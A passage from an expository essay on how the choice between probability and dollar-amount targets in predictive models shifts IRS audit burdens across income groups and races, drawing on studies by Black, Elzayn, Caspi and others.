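Amounts also seem to take more work to predict. *Target Variable Engineering* (Clark, 2023) compared the two kinds of target on data from Airbnb, Kickstarter and Yelp. Clark chose ten numerical targets from each site, such as a listing's price or the dollars pledged to a project, and made a yes-or-no version of each by asking whether it was above average, keeping everything else the same. The models had about 2,000 features and 10,000 training examples. For each target, Clark tried 400 combinations of settings and repeated the search 15 times from different random starting points.

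The models that predicted amounts took an average of 87 tuning trials to reach 95 percent of their best validation score, compared with 6 for the yes-or-no models. With default settings, the amount models did 39 percent worse on new data than after the full search, while the yes-or-no models did less than 1 percent worse. The amount models' results also varied far more between random starts, which makes them harder to replicate. They also needed more data. With 1,000 training examples, they reached 39 percent of their best performance, compared with 59 percent for the yes-or-no models.

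Clark recommends yes-or-no targets "when possible" to save effort, but assumes that either kind of target would serve the final decision equally well. The paper leaves cases where the outcomes differ to future work, and those are the cases that matter for audits. Clark also judges predicted amounts by R², which is based on squared error and so depends heavily on the largest cases, but judges yes-or-no predictions by how well they rank positives above negatives. Some of the extra difficulty of predicting amounts may come from the use of R². An office with a fixed budget needs only a good ranking, and Clark did not test how hard it is to rank cases by amount.

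Still, the results suggest why teams might drift towards yes-or-no targets. Guerdan and colleagues describe a data scientist who set out to predict heart complications in people with diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. A team that drops targets when its early models predict them poorly would tend to drop amounts more often, especially if it did little tuning. This is an inference. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas observed switched to a yes-or-no target to simplify its data, not because amounts had proved harder to predict.

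### Cases nobody investigated

All these methods assume that labels are available, but a tax office knows what someone owes only if it has audited them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the amounts that audits record, because ordinary audits do not examine every issue on a return, according to *Audit Disparities*, a study of race and IRS audits. Such an audit may correctly record that someone owes tax but understate how much.

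The larger danger is that investigators choose cases for reasons missing from the model's data. Suppose auditors check modest-looking returns only after a tip-off, and eight of the ten people they audit turn out to owe $20,000 each. A model trained without any record of the tips would predict an average of $16,000 owed on modest-looking returns. Auditors who followed it would audit thousands of people nobody had reason to suspect.

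*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this kind of failure in models that detect heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm a blocked artery only with an invasive test, which few patients have. The researchers trained three models on tested emergency patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting deaths and other serious cardiac events within 30 days, which means that patients rated as riskier tended to be less likely to have these events.

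The proposed explanation is that doctors send patients with normal-looking ECGs for the test only when something else is worrying, such as their symptoms or a blood result. A normal ECG can therefore go with disease among tested patients, even though it usually indicates low risk among the rest. In a simulation, the ranking reversed even when the model estimated risk perfectly among tested patients, so better training on the same labels would not have helped. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones worked when it used both the ECG and the information behind the doctors' decisions, but not when it used the ECG alone.

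Changing the target made a large difference. The researchers trained further models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had the invasive test, and applied them to the untested emergency patients. A model trained to detect fully or almost fully blocked arteries, which tend to show up on an ECG, scored 0.71 at predicting serious events. One trained to detect unstable angina, which often does not show up, scored 0.31. A model trained on a broad target that included both scored 0.52, little better than guessing.

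The drop between tested and untested patients is not a clean measurement, because the researchers had to use a different outcome for each group. The comparison between targets is stronger because it uses the same patients and the same outcome. All the targets were yes-or-no, so the study does not show whether predicting amounts would work better or worse. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed noticed a similar flaw in a model for coeliac disease, which was trained only on patients who already looked ill enough to test. The model predicted those test results well, but the team could not fix the flaw and dropped the project. Tax agencies can address this problem by auditing some people at random, but hospitals usually have no equivalent.

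## Tax audits: how the burden moves across incomes

The IRS audits roughly 15,000 people a year at random through its National Research Program, which Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The agency sorts returns into classes by income and by the credits people claim, then draws returns at random within each class. Examiners go through each selected return almost line by line, and the agency weights the results to represent all taxpayers. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally and to train the formula that scores returns for some of its ordinary audits.

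These records come from audits that the IRS assigned at random, so they largely avoid the selective labels problem. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues had no such sample for Italy in *Refining public policies with machine learning*. They trained their models on sole traders whom officials had chosen to audit, and needed a special method to account for that choice. Even in random audits, examiners miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so the amounts recorded for them are probably too low.

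Black and colleagues asked whether better models would narrow the mismatch between who owes tax and whom the IRS audits. In the random audits, the average amount owed is largest in the top tenth of incomes. But in ordinary audits after 2010, people reporting between about $6,700 and $26,000 faced a higher audit rate than any of the tenths above them. Audit rates also differ by race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers.

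### One set of returns, two targets

The researchers had about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, and used three-quarters to build each model and the rest to test it. In the test, each model scored every return and selected the top 0.644 percent, which was the average audit rate in those years. Nationally, that is equivalent to 1,125,000 audits a year. The probability target used the $200 cutoff, and the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of amounts at each end.

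The linear method in the table is linear discriminant analysis, which scores a return by adding up its weighted features. It is a rough stand-in for the confidential formula the IRS has long used. The number of fruitless audits is the no-change rate multiplied by 1,125,000.

| Model | Target | Revenue | No-change rate | Fruitless audits | Overlap with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear method | Probability | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 144,000 | 0.09 |
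| Random forest | Probability | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 39,000 | 0.00 |
| Boosted trees | Probability | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 47,000 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | Magnitude | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 262,000 | 0.23 |
| Boosted trees | Magnitude | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 225,000 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | True amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Changing the random forest's target from probability to amount brought in $7.17 billion more a year and added about 223,000 fruitless audits. That is roughly $32,000 in extra revenue for each additional fruitless audit.

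The totals fit the rule for when two people trade places in the rankings. Under the probability target, 96.5 percent of the random forest's audits found a debt above $200, and dividing the revenue by the number of those successful audits gives about $2,800 each. Under the magnitude target, 76.7 percent of audits found such a debt, and the same division gives about $11,800 each. The share of successful audits fell by a factor of 1.26, while the average revenue from each rose by a factor of 4.2.

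Changing the target also shifted audits toward higher incomes. With the probability target, the random forest selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and almost nobody in the top fifth. With the magnitude target, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income, much as the oracle's did. The match was closer for income groups than for individuals. Even the better of the two magnitude models missed 77 percent of the people the oracle selected and collected about a third as much revenue as the oracle.

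These are reported incomes, which are all the IRS can see when it chooses whom to audit. The oracle selected a fair number of people who reported little or no income, but some people who look poor on paper have hidden their income. When the researchers sorted people by corrected income instead, nearly all the oracle's choices were in the upper third.

### Why the more accurate classifier passed over high earners

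The linear method predicted the same target as the probability version of the random forest, but its audit rate rose roughly with income and it collected twice as much. The random forest was the more accurate classifier, with a no-change rate about a quarter as high. Among models that predicted probability, greater accuracy therefore shifted audits away from the group that underreports most often.

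Black and colleagues suggest that this happens because misreporting by high earners is harder to predict. An office that can audit only a few people picks those with the highest predicted chance of owing, and a group can have a high average without including any of them. Suppose that among 1,000 lower-income people, 30 have a 97 percent chance of owing and the rest have a 20 percent chance, for an average of 22 percent. Among 1,000 higher-income people, everyone has a 60 percent chance. If the office can do 12 audits and its model is good enough to identify those 30 people, all 12 audits will go to the lower-income group. With a cruder model that can't distinguish people within each group, everyone is rated at their group's average, 22 or 60 percent, and all 12 audits will go to the higher-income group.

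Henderson and colleagues found a related pattern in random audits from 2006 to 2014. Their models predicted amounts, and the size of the errors varied systematically across returns, with signs of greater uncertainty at high incomes. They list three possible causes: there may be too few high-income returns to learn from, the audits may miss much of what high earners owe, or the returns may lack the information that would identify evasion. More random audits of high earners would fix only the first problem. Black and colleagues favour collecting more information, such as reports from offshore financial institutions.

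Uncertainty about what high earners owe does not justify auditing more of them regardless of what a model predicts. Henderson and colleagues tried a rule that gave extra weight to returns whose predicted debts were more uncertain. It selected more people with incomes above $1 million than a plain ranking by predicted amount, but recovered no more money. The plain ranking recovered $43.6 million from its simulated audits and had a no-change rate of 36.5 percent, while a random selection of the same size recovered $12.7 million and had a no-change rate of 53.1 percent. In their experiments, the methods that recovered more also tended to have lower no-change rates. The trade-off between revenue and fruitless audits that Black and colleagues found comes from changing the target, and a better model of amounts can improve both.

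### Where the fruitless audits fell

Fairness depends on who received the fruitless audits, and there is less evidence about that. Black and colleagues do not report no-change rates by income, but they report false positive rates by income for the probability version of the random forest. About 4 in every 1,000 compliant people in the tenth of filers starting at $26,000 would have been audited, while the rate in every other tenth rounded to zero. A tenth of all filers is about 17.5 million people, so that group could account for nearly all of the 39,000 fruitless audits. But the test set contained only about 18,000 returns, so the pattern probably rests on a handful of actual people.

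The paper has no matching figures for the models that predicted amounts. Most of the audits those models selected fell on people with higher incomes, so it is reasonable to infer that most of the fruitless ones did too. But nobody has shown this, and the no-change rate could differ between the richer and poorer people selected.

If the inference is right, switching to the magnitude target spared a fairly small number of compliant people on modest incomes from audits, but led to audits of a much larger number of compliant people on higher incomes. With the random forest, the switch produced 6.7 times as many fruitless audits, so the total harm to compliant people would be equal only if a fruitless audit did 6.7 times as much harm to someone selected under the original target as to someone selected under the magnitude target. The study measured only what audits cost the IRS, so its data can't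 show whether that is true.

### Constraining the classifier

A developer who noticed that a classifier was avoiding the top fifth might leave the target alone and add a fairness constraint. Black and colleagues tried four, all on the random forest with the probability target. Three came from the standard literature on fair algorithms:

- Demographic parity requires the same audit rate at every income.
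- Equal true positive rates require the same audit rate for non-compliant people at every income.
- Equalised odds require that too, and also the same audit rate for compliant people at every income.

The fourth was monotonicity, the rule that the audit rate may not fall as income rises.

| Constraint | Revenue | No-change rate | Overlap with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0.00 |
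| Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | 0.08 |
| Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | 0.04 |
| Equalised odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | 0.04 |
| Monotonicity | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | 0.01 |

Requiring equal true positive rates reduced revenue by more than three-quarters and did not equalise the rates. The software enforced the constraint on all the model's yes-or-no predictions in the training data, where the rates were nearly equal, between 97.9 and 99.6 percent. But the IRS would audit only the top 0.644 percent of returns. Within that small selection, the share of non-compliant people who would be audited ranged from 0.9 percent in the second-highest tenth of incomes to 3.4 percent, nearly four times as high, in the lowest tenth.

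The monotonicity constraint worked better because the researchers applied it directly to the final list. They chose the audits that maximised the total predicted probability of misreporting, on the condition that no tenth of incomes received fewer audits than the one below it. This lowered revenue by only $50 million and added about 5,600 fruitless audits. The list only just met the condition, since everyone from the fourth tenth upwards faced the same audit rate. It also shared only 1 percent of its names with the oracle's list. Within each income group, the audits still went to people who almost certainly owed something, so the high earners added to the list were not the ones with large debts. Changing the target raised revenue by 140 times the amount lost to this constraint and, without any constraint, produced an audit rate that rose almost steadily with income.

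### A budget in dollars

All the lists so far have contained the same number of audits, regardless of cost. The researchers estimate that the random forest's list would take $80 million of examiners' time under the probability target and $500 million under the magnitude target, or about $71 and $444 per audit. By the same measure, the IRS spent an average of $125 million a year from 2010 to 2014. The magnitude target's extra revenue therefore depended on spending about six times as much as under the probability target, and four times as much as the IRS had spent.

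Audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. They often require an interview or a visit, while the IRS audits many lower-income people by letter, especially those who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers.

Black and colleagues then fixed the budget at $125 million and spent it in two ways. They either worked down each model's ranking until the money ran out, or re-ranked people by predicted return divided by the cost of auditing them.

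| Model | Target | Revenue, original ranking | No-change rate | Revenue, return on cost | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear method | Probability | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Random forest | Probability | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Random forest | Magnitude | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | True amount | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

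Under the original rankings, the magnitude target raised less revenue than the probability target because its expensive audits used up the budget early. Accounting for audit costs mattered more than the choice of target. Ranking audits by return on cost raised revenue several times over, but it directed nearly all of them at people with low incomes, whichever target the model predicted.

This ranking would also greatly increase the number of people audited. The most that 1,125,000 audits can recover is the oracle's $29.4 billion, so reaching $41 billion must have required more audits than that, even for the oracle. The same is almost certainly true of the other models. If 35 percent of audits result in no change, more than 1,125,000 audits would include at least 390,000 fruitless ones, most of them among people with low incomes. Compliant low earners would fare worse than under any list in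 the first table.

The calculation implies that the IRS could collect about $169 for every dollar it spent, and it probably overstates the return on cheap audits. The amounts come from random audits that covered whole tax returns, but the costs come from ordinary audits, many of them letters about a single credit. A letter is unlikely to recover everything that a line-by-line examination would find.

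Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used internal IRS accounts to measure costs more fully. Examiners' hours on audits made up only a fifth of the full cost, and the rest was management, buildings, technology and other staff costs. In-person audits initially recovered an average of $2.17 per dollar spent, but the return was higher for audits of the rich. An audit in the bottom half of incomes cost $5,218 and recovered 96 cents per dollar spent, while one in the top 0.1 percent cost $15,170 and recovered $6.29 per dollar. The expensive audits here cost about three times as much as the cheap ones, rather than 41 times.

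The two studies are compatible, because Boning and colleagues left out audits by mail. An agency that ranks people by return on cost will concentrate on low earners if it can check them by letter and on high earners if it has to see everyone in person. Black and colleagues stress that the low cost of mail audits is partly a policy choice, helped by the rule that treats a failure to reply as an admission. They cite a study of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit in which up to 75 percent ended in a finding of non-compliance because the person did not reply, the letter was undeliverable or the response was insufficient. An audit of someone who was entitled to the credit but never opened the letter would count as successful, so a low no-change rate in ordinary mail audits can conceal wrongful findings.

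It is less clear whether the IRS was choosing audits for their return on cost. Its audits in 2014 looked much like the return-on-cost list, and Black and colleagues suggest that a shrinking budget may be part of the reason. But Boning and colleagues found that revenue per hour of in-person auditing stayed level while audit rates fell by 40 percent between tax years 2010 and 2014. Revenue per hour should have risen if the agency had been cutting its least profitable audits first. Audits that checked eligibility for the Earned Income Tax Credit explain much of the pattern by themselves. Without them, the 2014 audit rate for people reporting almost no income falls from about 1.2 percent to about 0.7 percent.

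Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's models or procedures, so their results describe what each target would do but cannot establish what caused the audits of those years. Outsiders still have little information about those models and procedures. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 126 uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to list publicly or exempt as research.

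### What one more audit is worth

Revenue, fruitless audits and income all matter, and comparing the lists requires some way of weighing them. Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, derive one from the economics of taxation. For a group of people who look alike to the tax agency, they approximate the benefit to society of one more audit as

(R − K) − g × (R + H) − β × Var(R) + T × ε × [1 − q(1 + r)] / q.

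R is the average amount an audit recovers, including penalties. K is what the audit costs the agency, and H is what it costs the taxpayer in time and money. The weight g is the value of a dollar to people in this group relative to its value to the average person, so it is above 1 for the poor and below 1 for the rich. The last two terms cover uncertainty and deterrence.

The low-stakes and high-stakes groups from the earlier example illustrate the first two terms. An audit of a low-stakes person recovers $450 on average and costs the office $50, and an audit of a high-stakes person recovers $2,500 and costs $500. Suppose these audits also cost the taxpayers $100 and $200. If g is 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, the low-stakes audit has a value of 400 − 1.5 × 550 = −$425 and the high-stakes audit has a value of 2,000 − 0.5 × 2,700 = $650. The low-stakes audit therefore leaves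 society worse off, even though it recovers more per dollar the office spends.

If g is 1 for everyone, R cancels out and the two audits are worth −$150 and −$700. Moving money from a taxpayer to the government is then neither a gain nor a loss, so only the costs remain. An agency that ranks people by expected dollars therefore assumes that a dollar is worth more to the public than to the person who owes it, or that audits that recover more also deter more. The first assumption is easier to defend for rich taxpayers than for poor ones. When g is above 1, recovering more money makes an audit worse, other things being equal.

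The uncertainty term, −β × Var(R), is a reason not to use probability as the target. Var(R) measures how widely the amounts vary within the group, and β describes how g changes as the amount rises. Caspi and colleagues show that β is negative under common assumptions, because someone who owes more than expected also has more income than expected and needs each dollar less. So if two groups have the same average debt, the agency should audit the less predictable one more often. A classifier with a tight budget tends to do the reverse, which is how the random forest passed over high earners. Caspi and colleagues also show that more information always improves welfare in the model, before counting the cost of collecting it, so the agency would still benefit from reducing the uncertainty.

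The formula has no separate penalty for auditing someone who owes nothing; that person bears H, like everyone else who is audited. Caspi and colleagues remark that public discussion of minimising the no-change rate seems to reflect a wish to spare compliant people in particular. That would mean giving those people a higher g because they complied. Caspi and colleagues call such weights non-standard in economics, though the formula can accommodate them.

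In the deterrence term, T is the average tax people report, q is their current chance of an audit, r is the penalty rate and ε is the percentage by which reported tax rises when q rises by 1 percent. The term is usually positive, because people who face a higher risk report more. Because of this response, the best policy is often to set a probability of audit for each group rather than audit a fixed list from the top of a ranking. If everyone who filed a certain kind of return were sure to face an audit, people would file it only if it were true, and the audits would recover nothing. In *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, Paradisi and Sartori model taxpayers who know how the agency selects returns. In their model, the best use of predictions is to encourage honest reporting, and the audits themselves bring in very little.

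Caspi and colleagues had not yet applied their formula to audit data, and they acknowledge that ε is difficult to estimate. They also hold the type of audit fixed, even though the difference between a letter and a visit reversed the results under a money budget. Boning and colleagues estimate that people pay more tax for at least 14 years after a random audit, adding 3.2 times what the audit first recovered, with similar effects across most incomes. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance but that mail audits sometimes reduce it. A ranking by immediate return on cost would miss these later effects.

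Pakistan chose tax audits at random for a time, which makes it possible to test targets that look beyond the first payment. In *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2024) note that 80 percent of randomly audited firms were evading tax, so the likelihood of evasion does little to distinguish one firm from another. In a later version, *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2026) estimate that the country's actual programme lost about $1,700 per audit and that their best rule would gain about $2,800. Choosing people for the long-run effect on their tax payments did better than choosing them for the amount an audit would recover at once. The newer rule combines estimates of immediate revenue, long-run revenue and the government's costs for each taxpayer. The 2024 version also counted the burden on the person audited.

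## Tax audits: when the racial effect reverses

Black Americans have lower average incomes than other Americans, but a target that moves audits up the income scale does not necessarily move them away from Black taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues found that predicting whether people owed tax, rather than how much, shifted audits towards Black taxpayers when the models looked for unpaid tax of any kind, but away from them when the models looked only for overclaimed tax credits.

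### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record race. For about 148 million returns from 2014, the researchers estimated the probability that the filer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They assumed that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, so that

P(Black | clues) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black).

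Dividing this product by the sum of it and the matching product for non-Black people gives the estimated probability that a person is Black. The independence assumption is probably false, but the average estimate was 12.2 percent, the same as the Black share of the population in census data. The researchers also checked the estimates against voter records that list the race of 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers.

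They used these probabilities to calculate audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first counts someone with a 60 percent probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black one. This understates the racial gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black people more. The second fits a straight line to audit rates across all the probabilities and takes its values at 0 and 100 percent. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more, perhaps because their names or neighbourhoods are associated with poverty.

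Both conditions held in North Carolina, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The weighted average gives audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. The straight-line fit gives 1.71 and 0.36 percent, a ratio of 4.7. Estimating race from location alone, without names, made little difference.

### A gap among people who claim the same credit

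Most of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low-paid workers, who can receive it even if they owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for someone without children and $6,143 for someone with three or more. To count toward a claim, a child must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year.

The IRS audited 1.44 percent of EITC claimants and 0.31 percent of other filers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. In the researchers' preferred calculation, this difference in claiming explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. The IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, which accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the gap. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 percent.

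The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically, without using race, so the researchers think it unlikely that the agency treats identical returns differently. Differences in underreporting don't explain the racial gap in audit rates either, because Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than non-Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

### Two dollar targets with opposite effects

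To find out what might explain the gap, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. They trained random forests on the IRS's random audits, then selected the 1.45 percent of claimants with the highest predicted dollar amounts. One model predicted all underreported tax, while another predicted only overclaims of three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit, which helps with education costs. The rates below use the weighted average, which tends to give a smaller gap than the straight-line method, though both give gaps in the same direction.

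| How claimants are selected | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Oracle, total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Oracle, credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |

Both models predict amounts rather than probabilities. Changing which dollars count was enough to move the Black audit rate from 1.26 percentage points below the non-Black rate to 1.75 points above it. The oracles show a similar reversal, so prediction errors can't fully explain it.

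The two oracles selected returns with different mistakes. Of the returns the credit oracle selected, 80 percent wrongly claimed a dependant and 27 percent underreported business income. For the total-underreporting oracle, the figures were 27 and 86 percent. Among Black claimants, 26.6 percent wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16.3 percent of other claimants. The researchers suggest that one cause is lower marriage rates, combined with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

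The largest amounts of hidden business income, by contrast, belonged disproportionately to non-Black claimants. About 0.21 percent of non-Black claimants were among the top 1 percent of those who underreported business income, compared with 0.05 percent of Black claimants. Many of the people with large hidden incomes earn a lot but report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit.

Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme, the Dependent Database, as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The programme selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns the IRS audited in 2014. The simulated credit model also produced a racial gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual gap of 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the IRS's focus on credits is an important cause of the disparity. The IRS showed members of the team how it selects audits but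 restricted what they could publish, so outsiders cannot check the comparison against the real system.

### Predicting whether or how much

In an appendix to the study, the researchers separately tested the choice between predicting probability and predicting magnitude. They trained two more random forests to predict whether an audit would find more than $100, one for total underreporting and one for credit overclaims. In the table, the gap is the Black audit rate minus the non-Black rate.

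| What the model counts | Gap when predicting dollars | Effect of predicting yes or no instead |
|---|---|---|
| Total underreporting | −1.26 points | Raises the gap |
| Credit overclaims | +1.75 points | Lowers the gap |

A probability target therefore has no fixed racial effect, even within one tax agency and one group of claimants. The researchers also tried cutoffs other than $100 and found no consistent relationship between the cutoff and the gap.

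Elzayn and colleagues gave a simpler account in the first version of their study, a January 2023 working paper. Its abstract listed three policies that tend to increase audits of Black taxpayers. The first was designing algorithms to minimise the no-change rate, and an agency with that aim would use a probability target. *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* (Bryant and Huang, 2023) describes the test of total underreporting behind this claim. The yes-or-no model selected Black EITC claimants for audit at significantly higher rates than other claimants, while the dollar model selected them at lower rates.

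Many readers took this as a likely account of what the IRS was doing. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), published by an institute where one of the researchers is a senior figure, said that the yes-or-no model matched the observed pattern. Axios' *Who gets audited the most* (2023) reported that the IRS algorithm seemed to select returns with a very high chance of some underpayment, even a small one. Bryant and Huang were more cautious and stressed that nobody outside the agency knew its actual targets.

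The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in 2025. The July 2024 text of the article keeps the finding about total underreporting but also reports the opposite for credits, where a yes-or-no target would narrow the gap. The result for credits is the relevant one because the IRS appears to pursue credit overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues therefore conclude that the choice between likelihood and dollars does not appear to explain the disparity. Their new abstract no longer mentions the no-change rate and attributes much of the gap among EITC claimants to "a policy decision to prioritize detecting overclaims of refundable credits".

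### Do legal limits explain the reversal?

The law limits how much people can overclaim in credits, but someone who hides income can owe almost any amount. Elzayn and colleagues use this difference to explain why the total-underreporting oracle selects so many returns with business income. They do not apply it to the comparison between yes-or-no and dollar models, so the rest of this explanation is an inference.

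A cap on the credit can explain why predicting credit dollars does not concentrate audits on a few people with enormous debts. But a cap alone would only bring the rankings by probability and by expected dollars closer together. For a yes-or-no target to narrow the racial gap, overclaims below the cap must also differ in size between Black and non-Black claimants. They seem to, because disallowing a child can remove thousands of dollars of credit, and Black claimants more often claim a child who doesn't qualify.

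The returns that the two dollar models selected show how this could work.

| | Selected for predicted total underreporting | Selected for predicted credit overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Any underreporting | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Average underreporting | $10,164 | $5,952 |
| Any credit overclaim | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Average credit overclaim | $2,174 | $5,144 |
| Underreported business income | 83.9% | 31.4% |

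Hiding business income often makes people look eligible for credits, so most of the returns in the left-hand column also overclaim a credit. The two sets of returns are about equally likely to contain an error and differ mainly in the size of the errors, so a yes-or-no target gives an office little reason to prefer either set. When the target is total underreporting, ignoring size removes the priority given to business returns, whose filers are disproportionately non-Black, and the gap rises. The gap falls when the target is credits, because the returns that lose priority are those with large credit overclaims, whose filers are disproportionately Black.

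This evidence is indirect, because a yes-or-no model might select different returns from either set. Conversable Economist's *The IRS Audit Algorithm and Racial Effects* (2023) quotes another explanation from the working paper, which is that the available data allowed the yes-or-no model to give its highest probabilities of underreporting to more Black than non-Black taxpayers, even though the largest debts tended to belong to non-Black taxpayers. Black and colleagues found something similar for income, where classifiers passed over high earners whose misreporting was harder to predict. But predictability would explain both of the appendix's results only if the group whose underreporting was easier to predict was different for credits than for total underreporting.

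Evelyn Smith, a coauthor of the study, gave Stanford HAI a third explanation. Black taxpayers tend to have lower incomes, she said, and so have less opportunity to underreport large amounts. That fits the result for total underreporting, but it doesn't explain why predicting dollars widens the gap for credits.

### Which errors widen the gap

The model that predicted credit overclaims produced a racial gap of 1.75 points, compared with 1.08 for its oracle. Another part of the appendix shows how much of the model's gap comes from prediction errors.

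For each racial group, let s be the share of people the oracle would select. Let n be the false negative rate, the share of those people whom the model misses, and f the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom the model selects. The group's audit rate is then

s × (1 − n) + (1 − s) × f.

| | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the oracle (s) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
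| False negative rate (n) | 71.5% | 82.3% |
| False positive rate (f) | 2.24% | 0.89% |

For Black claimants, the formula gives 0.66 percent from people the oracle would also select and 2.18 percent from people it would not, which adds up to the model's audit rate of 2.84 percent. Subtracting the non-Black rate and rearranging gives the gap between the groups. With B for Black claimants, O for other claimants and D for the oracle's gap, it is

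(1 − s_O)(f_B − f_O) + s_O(n_O − n_B) + D(1 − n_B − f_B).

The difference in false positive rates contributes 1.33 points. The difference in false negative rates adds 0.13, because the model is less likely to miss Black claimants whom the oracle would select. The last term, the part of the oracle's gap that remains after the model's errors, adds 0.28. False positives therefore account for about three-quarters of the model's gap.

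However, a "false positive" here is anyone the model selected whom the oracle would not have selected. The oracle selects the 1.45 percent of claimants with the largest credit overclaims, so someone who overclaimed by $2,000 could count as a false positive. By this standard, about 77 percent of the Black claimants the model selected and 80 percent of the others were false positives. Yet 89 percent of all the returns the model selected contained some underreporting. Most of the false positives therefore owed money, so the rates of 2.24 and 0.89 percent do not measure how often the model would select innocent people in each group.

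The comparison of actual audits by level of underreporting is more informative about that. Even at the lowest level, underreporting of less than $1, Black claimants had the higher audit rate, so compliant Black claimants were more likely to be audited than compliant non-Black claimants. The true difference may be larger than the estimate, because people who were entitled to the credit but never answered the IRS's letter look like underreporters in the data, and non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

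Elzayn and colleagues also compared random audit results with a score that the Dependent Database uses to estimate how likely it is that someone has claimed an ineligible child. Among claimants whose children the auditors found eligible, the score wrongly flagged 5 percent of Black claimants and 3 percent of others. It missed 76 percent of Black claimants with an ineligible child and 84 percent of others. The score has a yes-or-no target, but that target is a wrongly claimed child rather than any overclaim above $100. Predicting the probability of a wrongly claimed child could favour much the same returns as predicting credit dollars, so the appendix's yes-or-no model for credits may not resemble the IRS's system.

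Missing data may be one reason for the errors. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's Social Security number was missing for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns and 37 percent of others, while the mother's was missing about equally often for both groups. That makes it harder to confirm the eligibility of Black fathers. The actual audit gap was especially large among unmarried men claiming children, at more than 4 percentage points. According to FedScoop, a GAO report says the IRS also identified limited relationship and residency data and outdated models as possible causes of bias in its own research.

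In one experiment, Elzayn and colleagues removed six features strongly associated with race from their model of credit overclaims. The revised model performed about as well at the actual audit rate, with a substantially smaller racial gap. An agency might be able to reduce the gap while still predicting overclaimed dollars.

### The cost of counting all unpaid tax

Switching the model's target from credit overclaims to total underreporting would have a larger effect but would also change the work auditors do. According to Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, the working paper's model of total underreporting detected twice as much underreporting as the actual audits. But the switch would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent. Auditing one of those returns costs an average of $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC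 returns.

Keeping the same number of audits would therefore increase examination costs nearly tenfold, although the extra underreporting detected would be worth much more than the added cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants. If it instead limited business returns to their current share of audits, the model of total underreporting would select more Black claimants than it would without that limit, but the racial gap would still be smaller than in the actual audits.

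Starting in fiscal year 2024, the IRS substantially reduced mail audits focused on refundable credits, according to a letter from Douglas O'Donnell, then its deputy commissioner, reported in Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The agency had also introduced a new scoring model for choosing EITC audits.

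## Payment fraud and benefit fraud

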